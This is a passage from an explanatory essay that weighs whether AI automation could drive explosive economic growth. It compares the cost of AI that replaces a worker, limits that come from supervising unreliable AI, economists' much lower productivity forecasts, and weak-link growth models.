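cost of AI that replaces one worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that the economy invests. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a brain, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, so the economy has to invest at least 20% of its output, as many countries already do. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that hardware prices halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back down to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

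The condition leaves out robot bodies and assumes that a rush to buy chips wouldn't raise their price. Carollo and colleagues find that the data-centre boom has already made memory chips more expensive. Binder notes that AI is typically far cheaper than people at tasks it can already do, such as transcription and routine translation. But those tasks suit AI best, so its cost advantage may not extend to work such as maintaining a chemical plant. High costs could delay fast growth by some years, but they would prevent it only if they stopped falling.

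Unreliable AI limits growth in much the same way as tasks that machines can't do. If one person has to supervise every 20 robots, the robots can't work more than 20 times as many hours as people do. One supervisor for every 200 robots would raise that limit tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that distrust could prevent explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks with people and σ were about one-third. Output could then rise eightfold, which averages less than 30% a year if it takes eight years or more. They consider both values pessimistic. A σ of one-third looks low beside the 0.45 to 0.87 they cite for capital and labour, but nobody has data on how much supervision a fully automated factory would need.

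### What economists forecast

Economists' estimates of AI's effect are far below Binder's. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both estimates use the same formula and differ only in their inputs.

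The formula essentially multiplies the share of work AI takes over by the cost saving on that work. If AI did 5% of the economy's work 15% more cheaply, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total. This is a reasonable way to value a tool, but it doesn't account for a workforce that builds more of itself. Binder also objects that Acemoglu's estimate in effect assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for ten years.

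In the most detailed recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, slightly above official projections. The researchers also described a scenario of rapid AI progress in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can do every job in an autonomous factory. Even in that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% a year.

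A summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under that scenario was 1.0% to 7.0%. To explain why growth might stay slow, they cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of infrastructure, ageing populations and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

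*AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports a later survey, from October 2026, in which 54% of 94 economists told the *Financial Times* that many or nearly all G20 economies would gain significantly from AI within ten years. "Significantly" can still mean a fraction of a percentage point a year.

### Where the gap comes from

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints.

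In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. In one version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 if machines eventually do every task, but growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of the tasks forever. In the other version, machines improve at the pace of American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and the paths with and without full automation look the same for 75 years.

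Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mostly because automation might come earlier than Jones assumes. The disagreement is about the timing of automation rather than its effects.

In a rough comparison using Binder's figures, a fully automated economy with today's saving habits could grow by up to 12% a year, against 2.5% in the survey. Reinvesting everything would raise that to 59%. Full automation directly explains the rise to 12% and makes the extra reinvestment worthwhile. Even 12% is well above 7.0%, the top of the economists' range, so they evidently don't expect the abilities in the rapid scenario to lead to full automation in practice. The survey stated that the scenario described what AI could do, not what firms would adopt.

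Fast-growth models have their own weakness: they can be right about what full automation would do but badly wrong about when it happens. The default scenario of GATE, a model from Epoch AI, had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*. 2027 is less than a month away, and none of these surveys points to growth near that rate.

Grilo's criticism of Binder therefore applies to the whole approach, because the calculations show what full automation would make possible but don't estimate how likely it is. Someone who gives near-complete automation a 60% chance this century, and accepts Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth if it happens, should put the chance of explosive growth at about 30%. Neither of those starting probabilities comes from data on steel or electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence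 in either direction, since the growth models have never been tested on an economy like the one they describe.
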